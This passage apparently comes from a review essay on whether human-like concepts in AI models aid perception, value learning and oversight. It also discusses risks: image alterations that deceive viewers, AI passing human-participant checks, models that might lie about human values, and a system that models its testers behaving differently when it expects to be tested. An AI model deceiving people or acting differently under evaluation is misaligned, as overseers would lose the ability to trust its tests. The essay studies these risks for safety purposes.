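The same method can make a picture easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robust networks to strengthen the features of a picture that indicated the correct answer. When people saw pictures of animals for 17 milliseconds, these changes raised their accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Ordinary tools for adjusting light and contrast, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, made no significant difference.

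They then used the method to teach beginners to tell apart four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and harmless and precancerous colon tissue. Learners began with easy, enhanced pictures and moved on to harder, unaltered ones. In the final test, which used only unaltered pictures, those learning moths got 60% right and a control group got 47%. Guessing would give 25%, so their margin over chance was 35 points rather than 22, or nearly 60% larger. The margin was 72% larger for skin lesions and 33% larger for colon tissue, and training took 20% to 23% less time. Much of this benefit may not require altering pictures, since showing learners easier pictures without enhancing them did about as well as the full method on moths and skin lesions.

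Nothing technical separates this use from deception, because the search raises the score of whichever label its operator chooses. As a control, the animal experiment included pictures that the team had altered to weaken the correct answer. The teaching use is acceptable because the learners agreed to take part, the chosen label was the correct one, and a test on unaltered pictures could show whether they had learned it. A company that alters its advertisements meets none of these conditions. Gaziv and colleagues, two of whom also belong to the L-WISE team, use consent to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and warn that their findings could help malicious people disrupt others' perception.

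But consent doesn't guarantee a good result. Talbot and colleagues warn that their skin pictures come mostly from pale-skinned patients, and that melanoma tends to look different on darker skin. Enhancing a picture of a melanoma could make it look more like a typical melanoma on pale skin. A trainee doctor might then learn to spot these faster but still miss melanomas on darker skin, even though nobody meant to mislead them.

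### Whose perception?

Muttenthaler and colleagues, who want to bring machine and human representations closer together, end their review of representational alignment with a short section on its risks. One risk is that it becomes harder to tell whether a person or a model produced something. They give no example, but online research could be one. Several of the experiments above recruited people over the internet and used simple checks to exclude careless participants. A program that groups pictures as people do, and hesitates over the same ones, would be much harder to exclude than one that makes strange mistakes.

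The other risk is that choosing which people a model should resemble introduces biases, and often nobody makes this choice deliberately. Elsayed and colleagues worked at Google, and Veerabadran and colleagues recruited the participants for their glimpse experiment from their own institute. Reznik and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 50 who lived in the United States and had English as their first language. Those restrictions are reasonable for a small experiment, but they become a problem if a developer trains a product on the results and describes it as seeing the way humans do.

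A developer could instead fit a model to each user. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits, such as ones that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5. They collected up to 500 answers from each of 246 people. A model tuned to the whole group predicted people's answers about 20% better than an untuned one, and tuning it further to one person added roughly another 5%. Individual tuning improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people, mostly on the digits that people disagreed about.

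Fitting models to individuals reduces the bias towards one group's perception, which would help anyone whose perception differs from the average. But it also gives a deceiver a model of a particular person. Wei and colleagues used their models of two participants to generate digits that the two would read differently. They report that this worked significantly better than a random baseline. Smudged digits are very different from faces or news photographs, and fitting each individual model took hundreds of answers from the participant, although a company that records what its users click on might collect similar data without asking.

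### How much does this add to ordinary fakery?

Elsayed and colleagues worry that someone could sway an election by altering a photograph of a politician to make them seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Neither they nor Veerabadran and colleagues tested this. Both teams showed that altering images can influence whether people choose "cat" or "dog". Veerabadran and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can target an impression such as trust.

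A campaign that wants voters to distrust someone already has easier methods. It can pick an unflattering photograph, retouch one, or use an image generator to make people believe in a meeting that never took place. The faintest alterations moved choices from 50% to 52% when people had to pick between two nearly identical pictures with little else to go on. Among a million people, that would be 20,000 extra choices, which is why Veerabadran and colleagues think that weak effects could matter at scale. But voters know much more about the candidates they are choosing between, so the effect of a slightly altered photograph would probably be much smaller than 2 percentage points.

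Faint alterations are harder to expose than ordinary fakes. Journalists can show that a faked meeting never happened, but a slightly altered portrait contains no false claim for them to check, and its changes can pass for noise. This would matter most where a picture has to stay close to the original and the viewer's job is to classify it. For example, someone could run the L-WISE method backwards on a hospital's files to make melanomas look like harmless moles. But an intruder who can alter the files could more easily swap one patient's picture for another's. Talbot and colleagues tested beginners, so their results don't show how easily the method would mislead a dermatologist.

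For now, the added danger looks small compared with that of ordinary image fakery. The large effects came from fairly large changes seen briefly, while faint changes had tiny effects on unhurried viewers. An experiment in which faint changes made unhurried viewers trust a face noticeably less would be a good reason to revise this judgement, especially if the changes worked better when fitted to the individual viewer.

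## Do shared concepts help a machine learn what people value?

A machine that works for people has to find out what they want, usually by watching what they do or asking them to rate things. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that the machine first has to share people's concepts. In one of their examples, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. A young child will think the tall glass contains more, even after watching the pouring, and may feel cheated if given the short one. The adult and child could agree completely that the shares should be equal and still quarrel, because the child has no concept of volume yet.

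Two parties can use the same word without sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. They also cite a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit or a still-attached part of one, and the pointing fits both. People usually understand each other because they have similar bodies and experiences, but Rane and colleagues think we should assume less shared understanding with a chatbot.

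### Working out what Alice wants

An earlier paper by Rane and colleagues, from 2023, puts part of this argument into mathematics. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The observer considers many possible reward functions R, each of which gives a score to everything that might happen, and asks which of them best explains the path a person took:

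P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible R seemed beforehand, P(path | R) is how likely a person with those wants would be to take that path, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The standard method assumes that the person knows how their surroundings work and plans accordingly. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption and infer the person's own simplified picture of the situation, M, at the same time:

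P(R, M | path) ∝ P(path | R, M) × P(R, M)

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Some made-up numbers show how the second formula avoids this mistake. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. In one, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two, it is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place. Assume that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite nine times out of ten, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there.

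| What Alice prefers | Does she know the buildings are unlocked? | Probability of her three trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the first two rows and gives a 90% probability that she prefers fast food. An observer who considers all four rows, and starts by treating them as equally likely, gets 0.909 for the bakery against 0.181 for fast food, which makes the probability that she prefers the bakery 83%. Without the trip to the street bakery, that probability would be only 36%, because someone who doesn't know about the buildings goes to the fast-food place whatever she prefers.

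Rane and colleagues ran this kind of inference on simulated walkers in three mazes. The walls had a few lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through, but some walkers treated them as solid. Each walker also had one of two possible preferences, which made four scenarios. In the scenario that matches Alice's, the standard method gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while the joint method gave the right one. Both methods did well in the other three.

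Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the reward a machine could lose by ignoring the person's picture of the situation. The limit is γrD/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest reward for a single step, γ (between 0 and 1) is how much later rewards count, and D measures how wrong the person is about where a step leads. They take this to mean that the risk grows rapidly. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a loose one in the mazes, so the simulations are better evidence. Someone who mistakes a notch for a wall is completely wrong about where a step into it leads, so D has its maximum value of 2 and the limit is 2γr/(1 − γ)². No plan can gain or lose more than r/(1 − γ) in total, so two plans can't differ by more than 2r/(1 − γ), which is lower than the formula's limit whenever γ is above one half.

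They also showed the same paths to 100 people. In three scenarios, 98% or 99% correctly worked out which goal the walker preferred, and in the hard one 70% did. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, though with only four scenarios this comparison depends heavily on the hard one. The instructions told participants that notches can be hard to see, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to them. So most people can allow for another person's mistaken view of the scene when told it is possible, but the study doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

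The joint method has the correct map of the maze and a model of the walker's incorrect one. A machine that shared Alice's picture, and so mistook the unlocked building for a wall, would infer her preference just as well but couldn't show her the way in. Calling concept alignment a "prerequisite" is therefore slightly misleading, because the machine has to be able to represent Alice's concepts but is more useful to her if it doesn't have to rely on them.

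Rane and colleagues gave their program the two possible pictures of the maze in advance, and they say such a hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in the real world. They want machines to make similar allowances there. For example, a machine shouldn't conclude that people have no interest in a government benefit if they may never have heard of it. But the more possible misunderstandings a machine considers, the more easily it can explain away what people do. If it can attribute any choice to ignorance, it can keep any theory about what someone wants. If the old man turns down a second cup of coffee, he may be polite or he may have had enough, and a robot that always assumed he was confused would never accept his refusal.

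### Generalising from two bad acts

People can also tell a machine directly how good or bad an act is. They can't rate every possible act, so the machine has to apply those ratings to similar acts that nobody has rated. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, ask how much it matters whether the machine's sense of similarity matches ours. They imagine a household robot whose owner scolds it for stealing sweets. The robot should then avoid other acts its owner would consider similarly harmful, without trying them first.

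They model the learner with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an unknown score from known scores and a table of similarities. In the simplest case, the learner knows the scores of two acts, y₀ and y₁, and meets a new act that is equally similar to both:

prediction = c_g(y₀ + y₁) / (s + c_p)

Here c_g is the similarity between the new act and each of the old ones, c_p is the similarity between the two old acts, and s is the similarity of an act to itself. The old scores count for more when the new act resembles the old ones, and for less when the old acts resemble each other, because the learner gains little more from two nearly identical acts than from one.

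Suppose stealing sweets scores −2 and refusing to pay a taxi driver scores −3, and the new act is leaving a café without paying. For the teacher, s = 1, the similarity between the two old acts is c_p = 0.6, and the new act's similarity to them is c_g = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.8 × (−5) / 1.6 = −2.5. A learner that underestimates c_g as 0.6 predicts −1.875, while one that underestimates c_p as 0.4 predicts about −2.86. Both misjudge a similarity by 0.2, but the first prediction is off by 0.625 and makes a bad act look milder than it is, while the second is off by only 0.36.

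With two known acts and similarities between 0 and 1, misjudging the new act's similarity to the known acts always does at least as much damage as misjudging the known acts' similarity to each other by the same amount. Wynn and colleagues extend this claim to any number of known acts, but their general formula is wrong because it doesn't reduce to the two-act formula when n = 2. With s = 1 and n known acts, the prediction should be c_g times the sum of their scores, divided by 1 + (n − 1)c_p. Under this corrected formula, the claim can fail. If 25 known acts have an average score of −2.5, with c_p = 0.6 and c_g = 0.7, underestimating c_g by 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.41, while underestimating c_p by 0.1 moves it by 0.52. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which mistake matters more in practice.

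The theory also predicts that errors keep growing as the learner's similarities drift away from the teacher's. They don't follow the U-shaped curve seen in few-shot learning, because this learner assumes its own similarities are correct and cannot discover that they are reversed. In simulations with deliberately scrambled similarities, learners got worse as alignment fell. Below a certain level of alignment, they did worse than a simple method that ignores similarity.

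### Fifty acts and ten values

To test the idea with human judgements, Wynn and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 acts, based on the justice section of a published collection of moral scenarios. The acts ranged from stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated the acts from 0 to 100 on each of ten values, including morality, honesty, compassion, popularity and difficulty. Other participants rated how similar the acts were.

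The learner's table of similarities, called a kernel, came from one of 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and four were GPT models that the team asked to rate how related two acts were. None of the models' similarities closely matched the human ones, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.40.

In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of ten acts, drawn from a set of 25, and received a reward close to the rating people had given that act. The team then stopped the learning and had the learner choose among the other 25 acts. An act counted as bad if people had rated it below 50. Throughout, the learner could change its predicted scores but not how similar it judged the acts to be.

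On the new acts, learners with more human-like similarities made fewer bad choices for nine of the ten values. The correlation was strongest for morality (−0.69) and weakest for enjoyability (−0.22). For all nine values, agreement with people about how similar the new acts were to the old ones predicted these results better than agreement about the old acts alone. The ranking of the two mistakes therefore held in these results, although the general proof of it fails.

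During learning, the correlations were weaker, and for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned learners made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners chose more acts rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0, and that their average rewards were higher. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that counting acts below 50 was a poor measure of harm.

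Difficulty was the only one of the ten values for which better-aligned learners were no better at choosing new acts that people had rated highly, perhaps because people differ too much in what they find difficult. The weak result for enjoyability fits this explanation, since people also enjoy different things. The research is meant to help AI systems adapt to individual users, but the team trained the learner on the average of 20 people's ratings, so the experiment doesn't test whether the learner could learn the values of one person who disagrees with the rest.

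As a control, the team also had learners predict the length of each description in characters, and compared human similarities with similarities based only on length:

| What the learner had to predict | Similarities it used | Bad choices per 1,000 while learning | Bad choices per 1,000 on new acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | Human | 38 | 18 |
| Morality | Text length | 594 | 438 |
| Text length | Human | 72 | 476 |
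| Text length | Text length | 31 | 531 |

For text length, a "bad" choice is just a description in the lower half of the scale. Length was a very poor guide to morality. But the control only partly worked, because on new acts the learner using human similarities did slightly better than the length-based learner even at predicting length. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few experiments in which the acts happened to be split in a way that hurt the length-based learner.

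The team also gradually mixed human similarities into each model's table, which improved every model's results. Like AligNet's before-and-after tests, this is better evidence than a comparison of finished models. But people may judge two acts similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the human table already contains some of the moral judgement the learner is supposed to acquire. The table would still be useful to a machine, but partly because it conveys people's moral views as well as their concepts.

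The experiment is also narrow. All 50 acts came from one category of everyday fairness, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Freezing the similarities isolated their effect well, but developers usually change a language model's representations during training. Feedback might then correct poor similarities that stayed fixed in this learner.

In a further test, nine chat models made the choices themselves, with the acts and past rewards written out as text. Most averaged less than one bad choice, and the worst averaged about three. With so few mistakes, the correlation between alignment and bad choices shrank to −0.16. GPT-4, one of the nine, could avoid acts that people disapprove of even though its similarity ratings had correlated with people's at only 0.40, presumably because its training had already taught it a good deal about those acts. However, asking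 a model how related two acts are may not reveal everything about its representations.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Some people who think AI is dangerous would not be surprised by the chat models' success. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whichever future scores highest on a function set by its user. The user wants to save his mother from a burning building and asks for her to end up far from its centre, which the device could do by hurling her out of it. Adding an Emergency Regret Button, with a huge penalty if he ever presses it, doesn't help, because a future in which a burning beam crushes him before he can reach the button still scores very well.

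Rob Bensinger, like Yudkowsky, wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued in 2013 that an intelligent machine can know what a person meant and still not care. An AI acts on the goal its programmers gave it. If they specified that goal badly, the AI may later work out what they wanted, but this gives it no reason to change its goal. A MIRI research agenda uses evolution to make the same point. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't turn them against contraception.

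Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes both of these arguments and agrees that a machine can know what people value without caring about it. But he thinks MIRI's writers also expected it to be hard to specify a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". By 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett concludes that this part of alignment turned out easier than MIRI had feared, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

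He also considers the objection that a powerful system would need better moral judgement than an ordinary person has. He thinks this sets a higher standard than Yudkowsky's essay originally did, because the essay is about judgements the user would make himself, such as preferring that his mother not be hurt.

Yudkowsky disputed this history in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part has always been getting the machine to prefer what people value, and no reliable method exists for this. Human values are complex, which makes the task more dangerous because there is more to get right. Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

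Another commenter, trying to identify the disagreement, suggested that if values are hard to instil because they are complex, a language model might make them simple again, since a programmer can now write a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Barnett agreed that this was a fair summary of his side. A sceptic replied that nobody thinks the telephone brought us closer to solving alignment, even though an instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short.

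The comparison with a stranger on the telephone is a good argument against the idea that access to moral advice makes a machine follow it. It is a less convincing argument against the usefulness of that advice, because a language model can answer millions of questions during another system's training, which no stranger could do. In the same discussion, Bensinger asked for concrete ways AI's command of language would help. One suggestion was to make systems reason in text that people can read, which is more a way to check a machine than to give it values.

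Others questioned the distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences, given that it also acts on them. Another was willing to say that current models care about our preferences, and thought the real problem was making powerful systems care robustly. Such systems would have no competing aims, generalise correctly instead of just seeking approval, and still behave well when they pursue their goals much harder. This framing is more useful because researchers can test how a system behaves in new situations without first agreeing on what it means for a machine to care.

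The experiments on concepts don't test whether a machine cares about what people value. The program that works out Alice's preference does nothing with the answer. The learner in the 50-act experiment does seek high human ratings, but only because Wynn and colleagues made those ratings its reward. Their formula works equally well if somebody rewards harm, so a human sense of similarity helps a learner find bad acts as efficiently as it helps one avoid them. For example, if stealing sweets scores +2 and cheating the taxi driver +3, the learner predicts +2.5 for leaving the café without paying and is likely to try it.

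The experiments are more informative about how much people would have to specify. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter argued that what matters is a goal's complexity relative to what the machine already knows about the world. The control experiment is a small example. Two learners learned from ratings of 25 acts and then chose among 25 new ones. The learner that used human similarity judgments made 18 bad choices per 1,000, while the one that compared only text lengths made 438. If a machine already has the right concepts, a modest amount of feedback can pick out something as complicated as morality. This supports Barnett's claim that values are easier to specify than people once feared. Having those concepts should also make it easier to give a machine good aims, provided that training can attach them to what the machine pursues.

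But the learner only chose from a list of ten ordinary acts. The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it searches through everything that could happen and finds futures that score well for reasons its user never considered. In a harder test, the learner would invent its own acts, and people would rate the ones it predicted would score highest. If its predictions stayed accurate as the search widened, we would have much stronger evidence that shared concepts make values safe to pursue. If they became less accurate, a machine's moral judgement could still be good enough to consult, but it could be dangerous to let the machine pursue whatever scored highest by that judgement.

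## Are machines with human-like concepts easier to predict and check?

Someone who uses a machine without fully trusting it has to check its work, but can test only a tiny fraction of the situations it might encounter. Testers therefore try a few cases and assume that similar ones will turn out the same way. This works if the machine treats cases as similar when the testers do. Someone testing the wolf detector that had learned to recognise snow would probably try many breeds of wolf and dog. The detector could pass every test if the wolves happened to be in snow and the dogs on grass, and the tester might not think to try a husky in snow.

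Shared concepts should also help a machine explain itself and help people correct it. If the old man's robot groups the things in his kitchen as he does, it can tell him that it left a cup alone because his hearing aids were in it, and he can ask it to be just as careful with the saucer. A robot that relies on patterns with no name in any human language can't give him a reason he would understand. But people may stop checking a machine that seems familiar.

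If capable machines arrive at human concepts anyway, developers get these benefits without having to train for them.

### Would any capable mind form our concepts?

One argument that machines with human-like concepts are easier to predict and check comes from *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, by the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2021). A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a short summary, such as the temperature and pressure, captures almost everything about them that matters on the other side of the room. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the world can be summarised like this, most human concepts are such summaries, and many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

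*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables. Suppose the first agent can work out the temperature of the gas from either of two samples, one taken at the left of the box and one at the right. The second agent has its own variables, M, which account for everything the two samples have in common, so once M is known, the left sample gives no further information about the right one. M must therefore determine the temperature. If the temperature could still vary with M fixed, the left sample would reveal it, and that would be further information about the right sample.

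So the second agent has the concept of temperature, in the sense that someone could compute temperature from the agent's variables. The theorem holds approximately if its conditions are nearly true. But it doesn't guarantee that the computation is easy, and it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to a machine that predicts much better than the people checking it.

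Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that everyone would end up with the same concepts. One distinguished useful abstractions, of which there may be many, from unique ones, which every mind would share. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who travel between two islands by tracking the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this third island for an emergency refuge. A third commenter found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because ideas of justice probably depend on people's social instincts and evolutionary history.

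Wentworth replied that minds needn't all use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims only that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so there is no second concept almost identical to snow that someone could confuse with it. This would explain how people learn a new word from a few examples. His answer works well for snow, but it doesn't settle whether justice is a natural abstraction.

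Language models provide some evidence that physical concepts are easier for models to learn. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) recovered hierarchies of concepts from the models' internal representations more successfully for animals, plants and food than for events and mental activities. It suggests this is because physical concepts depend on attributes people can perceive, such as shape and movement. If so, concepts that matter a great deal for oversight, such as harm and consent, may be among those that models are least likely to learn without help.

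### Are models becoming more alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that existing neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. They reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend toward simple solutions. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations.

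They also prove that, in a simplified world, certain learners end up with the same similarities whatever kind of data they use. Apart from a constant, the similarity of two things a and b becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often they occur close together. Suppose forks and plates each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would share only 1% of scenes, so their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If each scene has exactly one photograph and one sentence, the counts are the same in both, and so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues recognise that the real world isn't like this. They ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

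To compare real models, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model's space and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's space, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. They leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

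Some measures of similarity also rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that models can look more similar by chance if they represent each input with a longer list of numbers. Deeper models can too, because they have more layers to compare and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures were no longer matched with their captions, and counted only similarity above what this produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together but not on the distances between them.

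*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Earlier tests used only 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest to a photograph of a car might just be the other vehicles. In a larger collection, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models that both handled text, or both handled pictures, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the enlarged collections. Agreement between text and pictures stayed stable when the team counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Longer captions improved agreement only up to a point.

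Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. They agree that comparing ten neighbours in a larger collection tests finer distinctions. But they argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction may itself have removed the trend in overall similarity, because it adjusts for the best match across all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at fixed depths, the trend with model size still ran in the same direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in overall structure, but there is fairly good evidence that they share broad categories.

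Machines' judgements may match one another's and still differ from people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which the better object-recognition models often matched human judgements less well. Huh and colleagues report one encouraging case, in which the way colours occur together in either text or photographs was enough to roughly reconstruct how people perceive colours to be arranged. They also warn that developers often try to imitate human thinking, which could make models look alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

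*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of a resemblance to people. The team collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a language model and a model that also takes pictures, about the same 1,854 objects Mahner and colleagues had used. The maps fitted to those choices had 66 dimensions, many of them easy for people to name, and objects fell into human-like groups such as animals and tools. Nobody had trained the models specifically to imitate these judgements, although they had learned from a great deal of human writing.

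Models may have human-like concepts because they learn from human writing. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models copy people's compressed model of the world from human text, and don't model the world directly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar representations in different models don't show that the models have found a single underlying reality. The source of the resemblance matters to people checking these systems because it affects how long the resemblance will last. More capable systems should keep human concepts if those are the best way to understand the world, but if models have them because they imitate people, training that rewards results instead could lead models to develop different concepts.

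### Learning a machine's concepts

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. It plays far better than any person, so some of its concepts may be new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal space that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it considered and rejected. They kept a concept only if it was poorly represented in human games and if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices, they tried new positions, and all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than they had in the first round.

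People can therefore learn some machine concepts that are unfamiliar to them. This matters because limiting a machine to concepts people already have could make it less capable. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The players learned to find the moves, which is easier than predicting when AlphaZero would be wrong. The team also kept only teachable concepts, which left out the ones that would most worry someone checking the machine.

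A machine's choices are also easier to test in chess than in most fields. A grandmaster who doesn't understand a move can play on and see who wins, but a doctor who doesn't understand why a program recommends an operation can't try both options on the same patient. If it took some of the best players in the world to learn AlphaZero's concepts, checking an unfamiliar medical program could require experts who have little time to study it.

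### Reading the features inside vision models

People can also check a model by looking inside it, and some models are easier to interpret than others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns called features. Ideally, each feature responds to one kind of thing, such as a wheel or a striped surface.

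Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the responsible areas highlighted. Some then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature and rated their confidence. The team then measured how similar the descriptions were to one another. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

| Model | Score for clicking in the right place (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
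| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained on labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger model trained on labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are general-purpose models that developers build many products on. All four were harder to read than the larger of the two older models trained on labelled pictures, which is about their size. This may be partly because people chose the categories that the two older models learned.

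The models' interpretability had no statistically significant relation to how well they classified pictures, divided them into regions or told objects apart. But six models are too few to rule out a trade-off, and those that were better at dividing pictures into regions tended to be harder to interpret, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.77. The safer conclusion is that more capable models were not easier to interpret.

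Features were easier to read when they responded to a small area of the picture, and in models that agreed with people about broad categories. The correlation between that agreement and the clicking score was 0.84 on the THINGS judgements and 0.71 on Levels, the dataset built for AligNet, though only the first was statistically significant. Interpretability had no clear relation to agreement about fine distinctions or to whether a model attended to the same parts of a picture as people do. Colin and colleagues suggest training models on odd-one-out judgements to make their features easier to read. AligNet does this, but none of the six models had been trained that way, so the suggestion still needs a test that compares models before and after the training.

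People also felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement, so a checker who relied on that confidence would have trusted the wrong model.

An earlier way of measuring interpretability had a similar problem. Participants saw examples that strongly activated a part of the network and others that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples with nearly useless ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, because they could rule out the wrong picture. The first model had seemed easier to understand because it scored 83% against the second's 80%, but its score was less far above its baseline.

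### Expecting a machine to err like a person

People who see someone solve a difficult equation usually assume that the person can add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses about language models. Across 79 kinds of task, they gathered about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. The guesses followed consistent patterns that a program could learn to predict, but the models' strengths and weaknesses often didn't fit those patterns.

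The team found that a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it, especially when mistakes are serious. Suppose, for example, that people trust a weak model with 20 tasks and it gets 19 right. They are more impressed by a stronger model, so they trust it with 60, and it gets 51 right. If a correct answer gains one point and a mistake loses one, the stronger model scores 42 and the weak one 18. If a mistake loses ten points, the stronger model scores −39 and the weak one 9. The stronger model might be better on every task and still do more damage, because people gave it tasks they should have done themselves.

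Even when a machine gives better answers, people still need to be able to tell when to rely on them. A fluent explanation can make that harder. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A person who explains something at length often does know more about it, but a language model can write at length about anything, so the length of its explanation is an unreliable sign that its answer is correct.

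Agreement about broad categories can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an app for mushroom pickers separates mushrooms from berries, as its users do. Passing a few tests of this would be reassuring, but the user's life depends on whether the app can tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous one that looks almost the same. Koepke and colleagues found that models trained on text differ most from models trained on pictures in such fine detail. A tester who knew this would spend much more time on poisonous lookalikes than on telling mushrooms from berries.

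A machine that shares people's broad categories is probably easier to check, because its features are easier to name and its behaviour is easier to test with a reasonable number of examples. This helps most when the machine also agrees with people on where one category ends and another begins in cases where a mistake would be serious. A friendly manner, a fluent explanation or a high average similarity score mainly reassures people, unless it also helps them predict what the machine will do.

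Developers could test whether human-like concepts make a model easier to predict by showing people some of its answers, asking them to predict its answers to new questions chosen by someone else, and recording how confident they are. If making the model more human-like improved the predictions, the change would help oversight. If it only made people more confident, they would catch fewer mistakes than before. Even if the results were good, developers would need to repeat the test with a system that can model the people checking it, because such a system might behave differently when it expects to be tested.

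## Why might an AI that models people be more dangerous?

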